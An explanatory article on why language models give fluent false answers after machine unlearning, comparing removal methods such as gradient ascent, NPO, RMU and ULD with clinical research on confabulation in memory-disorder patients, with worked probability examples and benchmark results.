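# Why language models confabulate after knowledge removal, and what research on memory disorders predicts

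## What knowledge removal and confabulation mean

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer gives out chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. After unlearning, a model often answers questions about the missing knowledge with a specific, fluent falsehood when the right answer would be "I don't know". Doctors call a similar behaviour in people confabulation, and have known of it for more than a century. Some patients with memory disorders sincerely give detailed accounts of events that never happened. Research on these patients has produced theories of why some people admit they don't remember while others invent an answer, and these theories imply predictions about models. No study so far appears to have tested those predictions directly on unlearned models, so findings in patients, findings in models and inferences from one to the other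 differ in strength as evidence.

TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, supplies a typical case. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors who do not exist. One of them, Jaime Vasquez, writes true crime. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, took a Llama 2 model that had learned the TOFU answers and applied gradient ascent, a removal method that runs training in reverse on the unwanted material. Asked what Vasquez writes, the model now described books of interviews about the collapse of the Chicago Tribune and the experiences of a family named Rivard. (Other methods led to other inventions, to the correct answer, or to a proper admission of ignorance.)

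Models also confabulate about real people. In an example from *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025), a model said that Benedetto Varchi, a Florentine scholar who died in 1565, was born in New York City, which did not exist in his lifetime.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

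$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A decoding rule then picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit.

Nothing in the formula corresponds to having no answer. Every probability is above zero and they sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises others. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "Isaac Newton was a famous ...", where its removal method lowers the score of "physicist". As a made-up example, suppose "physicist" starts at 70%, "mathematician" at 15%, and all other tokens share the last 15%. Lowering the score of "physicist" until its probability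 is 1%, with the other scores unchanged, raises "mathematician" to 49.5%. Newton was also a mathematician, so the sentence is still true, but if the second most likely token had been wrong, the sentence would have been false and just as fluent. One of the paper's sample outputs ends with the claim that Newton never existed.

Abstention, meaning an admission that one does not know, is also a string of tokens, and the model selects it by probability like any other. *Discrete approach to machine learning* (2025) points out that a convincing false answer may be more probable than a denial. Position probably matters too, because "I don't know" normally has to start within the first few tokens. Once a reply has begun "Jaime Vasquez was renowned for his books which", nearly every likely continuation describes the books.

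This explains why some answer always appears, but not why it is so often false, because models do abstain. When Shen and colleagues gave their base models 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, the models responded with apologies and statements that they could not answer. So the models could already abstain before the removal, but after gradient ascent, something about a question on Vasquez failed to trigger that ability.

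Removing a fact is difficult partly because a model stores its knowledge in numerical weights, with no record labelled "Vasquez" for anyone to delete. Researchers think that many facts depend on the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position in the text separately and alternate with attention layers, which carry information between positions. Shen and colleagues adopt the account that an MLP layer behaves roughly like a lookup table, in which the tokens of a name are the key and the layer's output is what the model has associated with that name. The same weights are also used for many other facts. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) attribute the damage that unlearning does to neighbouring knowledge to this overlap. They also describe a trade-off in which aggressive methods harm the model generally, while gentler ones preserve it but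 risk confident false answers.

### What unlearning is for

An unlearning task starts with a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep. TOFU has three forget sets, covering 2, 10 or 20 of its 200 authors. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) distinguishes unlearning from ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text) by its aim of removing specific information while preserving general performance.

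One reason to remove knowledge from a model is privacy, which is the purpose behind TOFU. Maini and colleagues have in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and invokes the "right to be forgotten", which European data protection law recognises. Another reason is copyright. Ji and colleagues say that a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter novels should neither reproduce their sentences nor answer questions about their contents. A third is to remove dangerous knowledge. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested removal on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects including biology. Lizzo and Heck also include biased reasoning, toxic responses and hidden backdoors among the things to remove.

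How much a confabulated answer matters depends on why the knowledge was removed. A made-up plot for a novel the model should no longer know does little harm, but a made-up career for a real person who asked for privacy may be worse than the truth the removal was meant to hide. In a medical example from Gu and colleagues, their model produced a fabricated description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of severe cardiovascular risks, after they applied one removal method.

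In principle, a clean way to remove knowledge is to retrain the model without the forget set, but Lizzo and Heck regard this as computationally infeasible in most cases. Researchers do build such retain-only models on a small scale, and often treat them as the ideal that unlearning should match. Yet a model could match the retain-only model perfectly and still confabulate. Shen and colleagues asked for the effective date of an invented contract, which was 06-02-1998. The model after gradient ascent answered 06-03-2007, and the retain-only model, which had never seen the contract, answered 05-09-2002. One example can't settle how common this is, but it does show that a model can give a false answer without having been damaged by a removal method.

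A model's outputs also do not show whether a fact has been erased from its weights or only suppressed, meaning that traces remain but the fact is blocked from the output. Results on TOFU may overstate how well removal methods erase facts, because its facts enter the model late, through fine-tuning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, an Alignment Forum post, reports experiments in which facts added by fine-tuning could not be recovered after unlearning, while facts from the original training could be recovered in all three of the other datasets.

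Unlearning differs from model editing, which changes a fact to a new value. An editor who wants the model to say that Vasquez is a romance novelist trains it towards that answer and can check whether it appears. Unlearning specifies what to remove, and many methods don't specify a replacement. Maini and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since work on editing aims to understand and manipulate models, while work on unlearning aims to protect privacy. Some unlearning methods blur this distinction by training the model on plausible substitutes for the unwanted facts. Gu and colleagues don't accept this as honest forgetting, because they hold that a fabricated substitute misleads users more than open uncertainty does. Explanations of confabulation should also treat these cases separately, because their false answers come from the training, which does not appear to be true of the Rivard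 family.

For models, confabulation means a fluent, specific, false answer given as fact without intent to deceive. Gibberish and refusals don't count. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists replies from several unlearned models to one question about the parents of another TOFU author. The reply that changes the mother from a doctor to a locksmith is a confabulation, but "I'm not sure" and a string of broken characters are not. Some research uses the word more narrowly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that no change at the time of answering can correct. Researchers also disagree about whether a clinical term suits models at all.

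### Confabulation in patients

In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in amnesic patients, many of whom were alcoholic and malnourished. The early literature describes hospital patients who insisted they had a funeral to organise or military duties to resume. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) uses a modern definition that counts both statements and actions as confabulations if they unintentionally clash with the patient's history, background, and present or future situation.

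*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She believed that she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her. Both women's beliefs had some basis in reality, and Schnider traces most such ideas to real experiences, mainly habits.

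In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished a spontaneous, dreamlike form of confabulation from what he called confabulation of embarrassment, an answer that seems to cover a gap in memory. Berlyne later wrote of "fantastic" and "momentary" confabulation, and Kopelman of "spontaneous" and "provoked" confabulation, which are now the usual terms (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023, *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*). Provoked confabulations are false memories that a person gives in reply to a question, and healthy people sometimes produce them too. Spontaneous confabulations are false memories that a person offers or acts on without being asked.

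A patient can show one form without the other. Belli and colleagues followed a man in his late fifties with Alzheimer's disease who was certain, wrongly as far as his family and doctors could tell, that his sister was stealing from his house. Nearly three years after his first visit, he scored zero on three tests of delayed recall. Yet he made no errors on the Confabulation Battery, a set of 165 questions that includes some to which the right reply is "I don't know", while his spontaneous confabulations continued. Unlearning tests for models consist of questions, so the false answers models give on them resemble provoked confabulation, and theories based on patients like the psychiatrist and the lawyer may apply less well.

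The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. According to Schnider, doctors now report the spontaneous form, which patients act on, most often after a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery and after head injury or encephalitis. This artery is a short vessel near the underside of the frontal lobes. Some dementias also cause confabulation. Caetano and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of confabulating patients had prefrontal damage. But some patients confabulate without any visible frontal damage, and frontal impairment in general doesn't reliably separate the amnesic patients who confabulate from those who don't.

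That last group is the reason for the comparison with models. Many people with severe amnesia do not confabulate. They have lost the memory, but they can tell that they have no answer, or at least they refrain from making one up. Schnider compared such patients with confabulating patients and found them far better at telling whether a memory belonged to the present. On Schnider's account, damage towards the back of the brain's memory system, around the hippocampus, determines how much a patient can store but not whether they confuse memories with current reality, which depends on damage further forward.

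Researchers disagree about whether damage to both hippocampi prevents confabulation. Belli and colleagues report a theory that links such damage to amnesia *without* confabulation, which would suggest that producing a false memory requires some functioning memory system. Schnider rejects the idea that the damage is protective, and points to patients who confabulated even with the most severe hippocampal damage. But both sides accept that severe memory loss can occur without confabulation. There is also some evidence that confabulation can occur without severe memory loss. Another of Belli and colleagues' patients, a 77-year-old woman, described journeys she had never made while most of her memory test scores were still normal.

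So memory loss alone does not explain confabulation in people. If the same holds for models, removing a fact should not be enough to produce a false answer, and some other function must also fail. The retain-only model's made-up contract date seems to count against this prediction, unless that function was weak or absent in the model from the start. People with amnesia could once notice gaps in their memory, but it is an open question how far language models ever can.

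An answer depends on at least five working parts, and the trouble could lie in any of them:

1. The removal itself, which may erase a fact, suppress it, or train the model into a new way of answering.
2. Recognition of the subject. The name "Jaime Vasquez" may still register as familiar after the facts about him have gone.
3. Checking of the candidate answer, the step that monitoring theories of confabulation hold responsible in patients.
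4. The source of the false details, such as the Rivard family or the New York birthplace.
5. The decision to speak or abstain, which turns on how good a candidate answer has to be before it comes out.

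## How removal methods change the answer to a question

Most removal methods are a form of further training. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss, so the choice of loss determines which answers become more likely and which less. Unlearning methods usually add two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

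Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss typically keeps the model's answers on the retain set correct, or close to what they were before. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) calls a method targeted if it specifies what the model should reply about the forgotten material, and untargeted if it only specifies what the model should stop saying. Of the main families, only training on "I don't know" replies explicitly trains the model to abstain.

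### Pushing the true answer down

Ordinary training on a question $x$ with the answer $y$ minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. Gradient ascent flips the sign. Its forget loss, averaged over the forget set $D_F$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

and lowering this loss makes the true answer less likely. What happens to the other answers follows from the softmax formula. If the scores could move freely, one training step of size $\eta$ would change them as follows:

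$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,p_i \quad (i\neq y)$$

Each alternative's score rises in proportion to its existing probability. The most likely wrong answer's score therefore rises most, and the score for "I don't know" barely rises if that answer was already improbable.

As a made-up example, suppose someone asks a model which city houses NATO's headquarters.

| Answer | Before | Brussels deleted, the rest rescaled | Gradient ascent until Brussels reaches 1% |
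|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| London | 4% | 40% | 79% |
| Paris | 3% | 30% | 13% |
| Antwerp | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Other cities | 0.9% | 9% | 1.5% |
| "I don't know" | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |

Deleting Brussels and scaling up the rest makes "I don't know" ten times as likely, but London is still 40 times as likely as "I don't know". The last column comes from applying the formula for the scores in very small steps, treating "other cities" as a single answer. London ends up with more than three quarters of the probability, and "I don't know" is about as likely as it was at the start. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this concentration on the most likely option the squeezing effect, and finds that it gets stronger when training keeps pushing down an answer that is already improbable.

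The example simplifies in two ways. It treats whole replies as single options, although a model generates them one token at a time. It also lets each score change independently, but in a real model all the scores depend on shared weights, so an update on one question also changes the scores for others.

Experiments on real models only partly match the example. In *ReLearn* (2025), one removal method moved Llama 2's second-choice token into first place, much as with London here, but gradient ascent went further and spread the probability over random tokens. Gemma had put most of its probability on a single token, and the suppressed probability went straight to random tokens. Brussels at 90% looks more like the Gemma case, so a real model might produce gibberish where the table has London. Gu and colleagues also found irrelevant tokens at the top after gradient ascent, though in their models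 a few of them took nearly all the probability. Fluent false answers plausibly come from moderate suppression and gibberish from heavy suppression.

The replacement can also be a paraphrase of the correct answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that suppressing an answer initially raised the probability of other high-likelihood responses, which tended to be close in meaning to the original. In the NATO example, making "Brussels" less likely could make "the Belgian capital" more likely.

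Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because $\log p$ keeps falling without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used it to stop a small model from giving harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches of training, the model answered such questions with only blank space. They accepted this outcome, arguing that training can't steer a model towards good replies without examples of them, and that giving no answer is better than giving an incorrect one.

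Models sometimes abstain even when the removal method does not train them to. When Ji and colleagues combined gradient ascent with a retain loss to remove facts about Isaac Newton, the model still gave his birth date and birthplace after one pass through the data. After five passes it apologized and said that it could not know the birth details of historical figures. It also denied knowing when Geoffrey Hinton was born, although Hinton was not in the forget set. After ten passes its output collapsed into "Sorry" followed by "Christmas", the day Newton was born, repeated over and over. The apology may have appeared because, in a chat model that has learned to apologize, an apology can be the second-ranked answer to some questions, as London is in the table.

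Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an attempt to prevent that collapse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from a standard method that trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. They used the true answer as the rejected reply and dropped the preferred one, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

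where $r$ is the true answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a setting chosen in advance. For each example, the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2\,r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=1$, it is about 0.02 once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability. NPO therefore updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with smaller updates as the answer becomes less likely. Neither method specifies a replacement answer.

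Easing off may make confabulation more likely, because it leaves the model fluent. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting outputs as having "similar templates but incorrect entities", and they count this as success, since a retain-only model answers the same way. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. Yuan and colleagues give an example from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The model was asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The correct answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but after NPO with a retain loss, the model replied in a complete, well-formed sentence that the author was Fatima Al-Sabah.

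NPO does not always keep a model fluent. Gu and colleagues tested an NPO model that had unlearned hazardous biology, and its correct answers on a set of general-knowledge questions fell from 1,591 to 53. They attribute the drop to NPO's loss having no lower bound, like that of gradient ascent. That explanation looks wrong, because NPO's loss can't fall below zero, which it approaches as the true answer's probability approaches zero. Their measurements still stand, but the drop must have another cause, perhaps the amount of training or how much the forget set overlapped with the rest of the model's knowledge.

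### Scrambling the representation

Other methods leave the answer alone and interfere with how the model processes the question. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the hazardous-knowledge questions that Gu and colleagues later used. RMU acts on activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Its forget loss is

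$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t}\left\lVert M_\theta^{(\ell)}(t;x)-c\,u\right\rVert^2\right]$$

where $M_\theta^{(\ell)}(t;x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ of the text $x$, and $L(x)$ is the number of tokens. The target is a vector $u$ of length one, multiplied by a constant $c$. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the entries of $u$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The other half of the method, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it, keeps the activations on retain-set text unchanged.

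Training with this loss moves the activations for forget-set text towards $cu$, but the loss doesn't specify any answer, true or false. The later layers convert these activations into token scores as usual, so which tokens score highest is a side effect. Since the model can still write fluently, one possible result is a fluent invention. The fabricated description of the painkiller Vioxx came from a model treated with RMU.

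The choice of target vector influences what the model says. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness. This raised two models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and the unlearning still worked. RMU therefore probably fails to produce abstention because its vector is random. ReVa, a method by Gu and colleagues, is based on the idea that a vector associated with admitting ignorance could replace the random one.

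Yuan and colleagues scramble the output directly. Their maximum-entropy loss trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary the same probability on forget-set text, as a model with random weights roughly would:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ME}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\left(P_t\,\Vert\,\mathcal{U}\right)\right]$$

$P_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$ of the question and answer together, $T$ is the number of positions, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The uniform target is meant to reduce the risk of false answers. It takes probability away from both London and Brussels, but it leaves the first word of "I don't know" no more likely than any other token. If training reached the target exactly, the model would produce random tokens,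 which are neither confabulation nor an admission of ignorance.

### Training on substitutes and subtracting a helper

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich built replacement answers for a model that was to forget the Harry Potter books. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to give answers from them. They then compared the scores $v$ of the two models:

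$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers a token's score only if the extra training raised it. After "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", it lowers the scores of "Ron" and "Hermione", so other names rank higher. The method also swaps names, which *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The original model completes "Paul Marston was born in", and training then teaches the model to give the same distribution of answers when Wattenbach's name replaces Marston's.

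One removal method trains the model to give a false answer, such as a wrong birthplace. Yao and colleagues note that a model trained this way may describe Harry Potter as an actor, a writer or a director.

Yet a small change to this method produces abstention. Liu and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over 20 different substitute names, and the trained model then answered more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by saying that the information was unavailable. They attribute this to the flatter distribution that averaging produces. As a hypothetical example of how this could work, suppose the model gives each of 20 people a different birthplace with 60% probability, and gives "unknown" 5% every time. After averaging, each birthplace has 3% and "unknown" still has 5%, so "unknown" becomes the most likely answer because it is the only one shared across the names. This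 method doesn't require adding "I don't know" to the training data, though the model must already give that answer some probability. Averaging reduced confabulation, but it also moved the model further from the supposed ideal, a retain-only model, whose distribution is more peaked, like that of the single-name version.

Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), the method behind the earlier Newton example, also subtracts scores, but it does so each time the model answers. Ji and colleagues train a small helper model on the forget set and subtract its scores from those of the main model:

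$$l_{\text{unlearned}}=l_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,l_{\text{helper}}$$

The training also pushes the helper towards giving every token equal probability on retain-set text. On a question about Aristotle, the helper's scores are all about the same, so subtracting them changes almost nothing. On a question about Newton, the helper scores the true answer much higher than the alternatives, so subtraction lowers that answer and leaves the alternatives in roughly the same order. Of all the methods, this comes closest to the table's column in which Brussels disappears and the rest scale up. As in that column, "I don't know" wins only if it was already near the top. Halfway through the helper's training, the combined model replied that Newton was never born and, in the next sentence, that he was an English mathematician and physicist.

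### Training on "I don't know"

The remaining family changes the desired reply. It pairs each forget-set question with an admission of ignorance and trains on the pair in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_F,\;y\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Yuan and colleagues draw the reply $y$ from a set $D_{\text{IDK}}$ of 100 phrases such as "I don't know". This loss raises the probability of these replies, which the other methods don't train directly. But the probability of the true answer hardly changed in their experiments.

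The reason is probably that the model generates a reply word by word. The loss makes the opening words of an admission of ignorance more likely and, at that first position, makes the openings of other replies less likely. The training includes no case in which the model has already written "NATO's headquarters is in" and has to choose a city, so the loss doesn't directly make "Brussels" less likely at that point. A related method, direct preference optimization, uses the admission as the preferred reply and the true answer as the rejected one, so it trains the model both toward the admission and away from the true answer.

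### Whether the fact is gone or only blocked

Whether a method erases a fact or only suppresses it matters for the comparison with patients. One disputed theory holds that damage to both hippocampi prevents confabulation. If the theory carried over to models, a model that retains traces of a fact should confabulate about it more than a model with none. This is only an inference, and the retain-only model that invented a contract date counts against a strict version of it.

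ULD leaves the knowledge in place because it never changes the original model's weights, so removing the helper brings the fact back. Training a model to answer "I don't know" also seems to leave most of the knowledge in place. Gu and colleagues applied a version of this training to Llama 3 and then asked the model multiple-choice questions about the removed subject. It chose the right option 70.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% before the training and about 25% for guessing.

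However, a low score does not prove erasure. After NPO, the same model scored 27.7%, which is close to guessing, but it had also become worse at following instructions. A model that can no longer follow a question's format will fail the question whether or not it has kept the fact.

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to forget on instruction. The user marks a word in the prompt, such as "Paris", and the model should reply "forgot" to any question whose answer is that word, while answering other questions normally. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. When the model was asked where to find the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" marked, its internal prediction near the end of the prompt was still "Paris".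 "Forgot" replaced it only in the final layer, at the prompt's last token. The researchers conclude that language models "pretend to forget".

The finding is narrower than that phrase suggests. These models had to keep the fact, because the same question with "Japan" marked still required the answer "Paris". The result shows that a model can learn to block an answer very late in its processing, but not whether gradient ascent or RMU works the same way.

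The averages are also weaker than the Eiffel Tower example. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers at which the correct answer was the top prediction. For models trained throughout their layers, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.42, which by their formula is less than one layer per question. When they trained only the last layer, the score was zero in nearly every test, which they interpreted as more aggressive forgetting. But training the last layer can't change what earlier layers compute, so the zeros more likely mean that this measure misses knowledge the model still has.

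Later research examines where probability goes when unlearning makes the original answer less likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* treats a shift towards rewordings of the true answer as a sign that unlearning was only apparent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also warns that gradient ascent and NPO may redistribute probability without removing knowledge, and notes that softmax can shift probability but never reduce it to zero. The rewordings are good evidence of suppression, since a model needs the fact to rephrase it. The softmax point is weaker evidence, because a model that never learned the fact also gives every possible answer some probability.

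Recovery is a more direct test of whether a fact was erased. If a model states the fact again after a change that did not supply it, the fact was still there in some form. By this test, the Alignment Forum experiments described earlier suggest that unlearning may erase facts added by fine-tuning but only suppress those from the original training.

Even after a stored fact is completely erased, a model may be able to infer it from other facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of a model that can no longer state that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but can still name each one's parents. In experiments on Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models, they found that after removing only the target facts, many of them could still be inferred from related knowledge. They therefore propose a stricter standard, which counts a fact as forgotten only if the model has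 low confidence in both the fact and at least one link of every chain of reasoning that leads to it.

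## What models say after removal, and how it is scored

Since most removal methods never train a model to abstain, an unlearned model should seldom respond that it has no answer. Gu and colleagues tested this by counting such responses. They applied nine removal methods to Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, and repeated several on Llama 3 8B. The methods targeted the hazardous biology in the WMDP benchmark. In the main test, the models wrote free-form answers to about 1,200 of the benchmark's biology questions.

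### How often models admit ignorance

The rejection rate is the share of questions to which a model declines to answer or says that it is unsure. After each rejection, Gu and colleagues asked the model whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and told it to reply only "yes" or "no". The model stood by its rejection if it said "yes" or declined again. Multiplying the rejection rate by the share of rejections that the model stood by gives the rejection rate after two rounds. The results for Zephyr include BLUR, a variant of RMU:

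| Model | Rejection rate | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.58% | 3.10% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |

Even with an explicit reminder to decline when unsure, models treated with scrambling or gradient-ascent methods rarely did so.

The two lowest rejection rates are too small to compare. A program identified rejections by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and words such as "sorry" or "unclear". Its false positive rate was 2.3% when checked against GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on 4,000 replies. A model that never declined could therefore score about 2%, which is more than the original model or the RMU model scored. RMU's fall to 0.19% is equally weak evidence, since it reflects a drop from about 16 apparent rejections to about two.

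The follow-up question is also a limited measure because it doesn't ask for the answer again. A model that replies "no" fails without making anything up, and a model that tends to say "yes" to any question passes.

Some rejections are not abstentions. A chat model may decline a question about pathogens because the question looks dangerous, and the program counts "I can't answer" as a rejection whatever the reason. Training on "I don't know" replies makes the two harder to tell apart, because the stock replies included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which is a refusal on grounds of harm. On Llama 3 this training raised the rejection rate from 5.92% to 15.01%, but the model maintained only about a third of its rejections. After two rounds its rejection rate was 5.3%, slightly below the untouched model's 5.6%.

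Gu and colleagues also ran two multiple-choice tests. In the first, they added a fifth option, E, "I don't know". In the second, they replaced the text of E with "I like the weather in California". A model that chooses E because of its meaning should choose it often in the first test and rarely in the second. After NPO, Llama 3 chose E 71.01% of the time in the first test and 71.12% in the second. Training had evidently pushed the model towards the letter E, or away from the other four, regardless of the text beside it.

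The preference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the positions of the options. The NPO model then picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time, both near the 20% expected from guessing among five options. For RMU, the figures were 18.32% and 15.51%. The unaltered model distinguished most clearly between the two. It chose "I don't know" only 9.87% of the time, but that was nearly three times as often as it chose the irrelevant sentence (3.69%).

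### An effect of removal or an old habit

RMU's low rejection rate does not show that RMU causes confabulation, because the original model hardly ever abstained either. The original model scored 64.7% on the standard four-option version of the questions. If it guessed at random whenever it lacked the answer, it could answer about 53% of the questions from knowledge and got another 12% right by luck. It therefore lacked the answer to nearly half the questions, yet it declined fewer than 2% when it had to answer in its own words. On this estimate, the original model already guessed habitually, and RMU may only have increased the number of questions on which it guessed.

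A control could separate the two explanations. Before and after the removal, researchers would also ask the model about things it could never have learned, such as the symptoms of an invented virus. If the original model confidently describes the symptoms, it already had the habit of making up answers. If both models decline, but the RMU model still makes up answers about the biology it has lost, removal has created a problem specific to the forgotten subjects. If the original model declines but the RMU model describes the symptoms, removal has damaged abstention in general.

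The experiment would need a model that already abstains often, because an abstention rate of 1.85% can hardly fall. The Confabulation Battery is a clinical precedent for including such questions.

Parts of this control already exist. While developing their own removal method, Gu and colleagues collected 20 unanswerable questions that the RMU model declined to answer. One asks how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. So the model could still abstain after RMU. But the prompt for those questions included lengthy instructions never to make anything up, while the main test used at most a one-sentence reminder, so the two results aren't comparable.

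In the shuffled multiple-choice test, the gap between "I don't know" and the irrelevant sentence shrank after every removal method, which suggests that removal has some effect. For Zephyr, a tendency that existed before removal still looks like the larger cause. Llama 2 may be different, since the models that Shen and colleagues tested did abstain before removal.

### Falsehoods, gibberish, leaks and false refusals

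A low rejection rate also doesn't show whether a model, instead of admitting it didn't know, produced a fluent falsehood, gibberish, or the correct answer that the removal should have blocked. On Llama 3, for instance, the NPO model rejected only 0.21% of the questions, but its correct answers on general knowledge had also fallen from 1,720 to 519, so many of its other replies may have been gibberish.

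For each of five removal methods, Tan and colleagues give the treated model's reply to a TOFU question about where the author Evelyn Desmet was born. One method, inverted hinge loss, penalizes the true next token and favours a likely substitute. The last column gives each method's forget quality, a TOFU score explained below. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two versions of the retain loss.

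| Method | Reply | Kind of reply | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium." | Correct | – |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | "Des nobody, a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, and evelyn" | Gibberish | 0.34, 0.13 |
| NPO with retain loss | "everybody." | Gibberish | 0.53, 0.51 |
| Inverted hinge loss with retain loss | A garbled phrase, then "Evelyn Desmet is a Belgian author" | Gibberish and a partial leak | 0.51, 0.42 |
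| ULD | "Evelyn Desmet was born in London, England." | Fluent falsehood | 0.89 |
| Attention shifting | "Nobody knows." | Abstention, roughly | 0.17 |

Only ULD confabulated here. "Nobody knows" counts as abstention, although it is false because other people do know. GPT-4 judged the replies and found no made-up answers from attention shifting, the researchers' own method. However, the model does not always abstain. Its reply to a question about Jaime Vasquez's birth starts with "Jaime was born on" and breaks down into garbled text.

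The baseline methods also differed widely in how much they damaged neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts about the other invented authors. The original model answered about 70% of questions about those facts correctly. Accuracy fell to 23% after gradient ascent without a retain loss, 26% after NPO, 33% after inverted hinge loss and 56% after ULD. ULD, which preserved the most knowledge of these four, was also the method that gave the fluent false birthplace. This fits the trade-off that Tan and colleagues describe, though a single reply is weak evidence for it.

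*REDaCT* (2026) tests removal from reasoning models on TOFU and sorts their replies into refusals, hallucinations, collapsed reasoning and leaks. After gradient ascent and two variants of it, more than 92% of the non-leaking replies on the two larger forget sets contained made-up details. The replies about Desmet were gibberish instead, perhaps because the experiments differed in how strongly they suppressed the true answers. Even training directly on "I don't know" replies was unreliable, producing refusals to 74.1%, 12.5% and 42.4% of the questions in the three forget sets. Models trained with a version of RMU for reasoning models rarely made things up, but largely because their reasoning collapsed.

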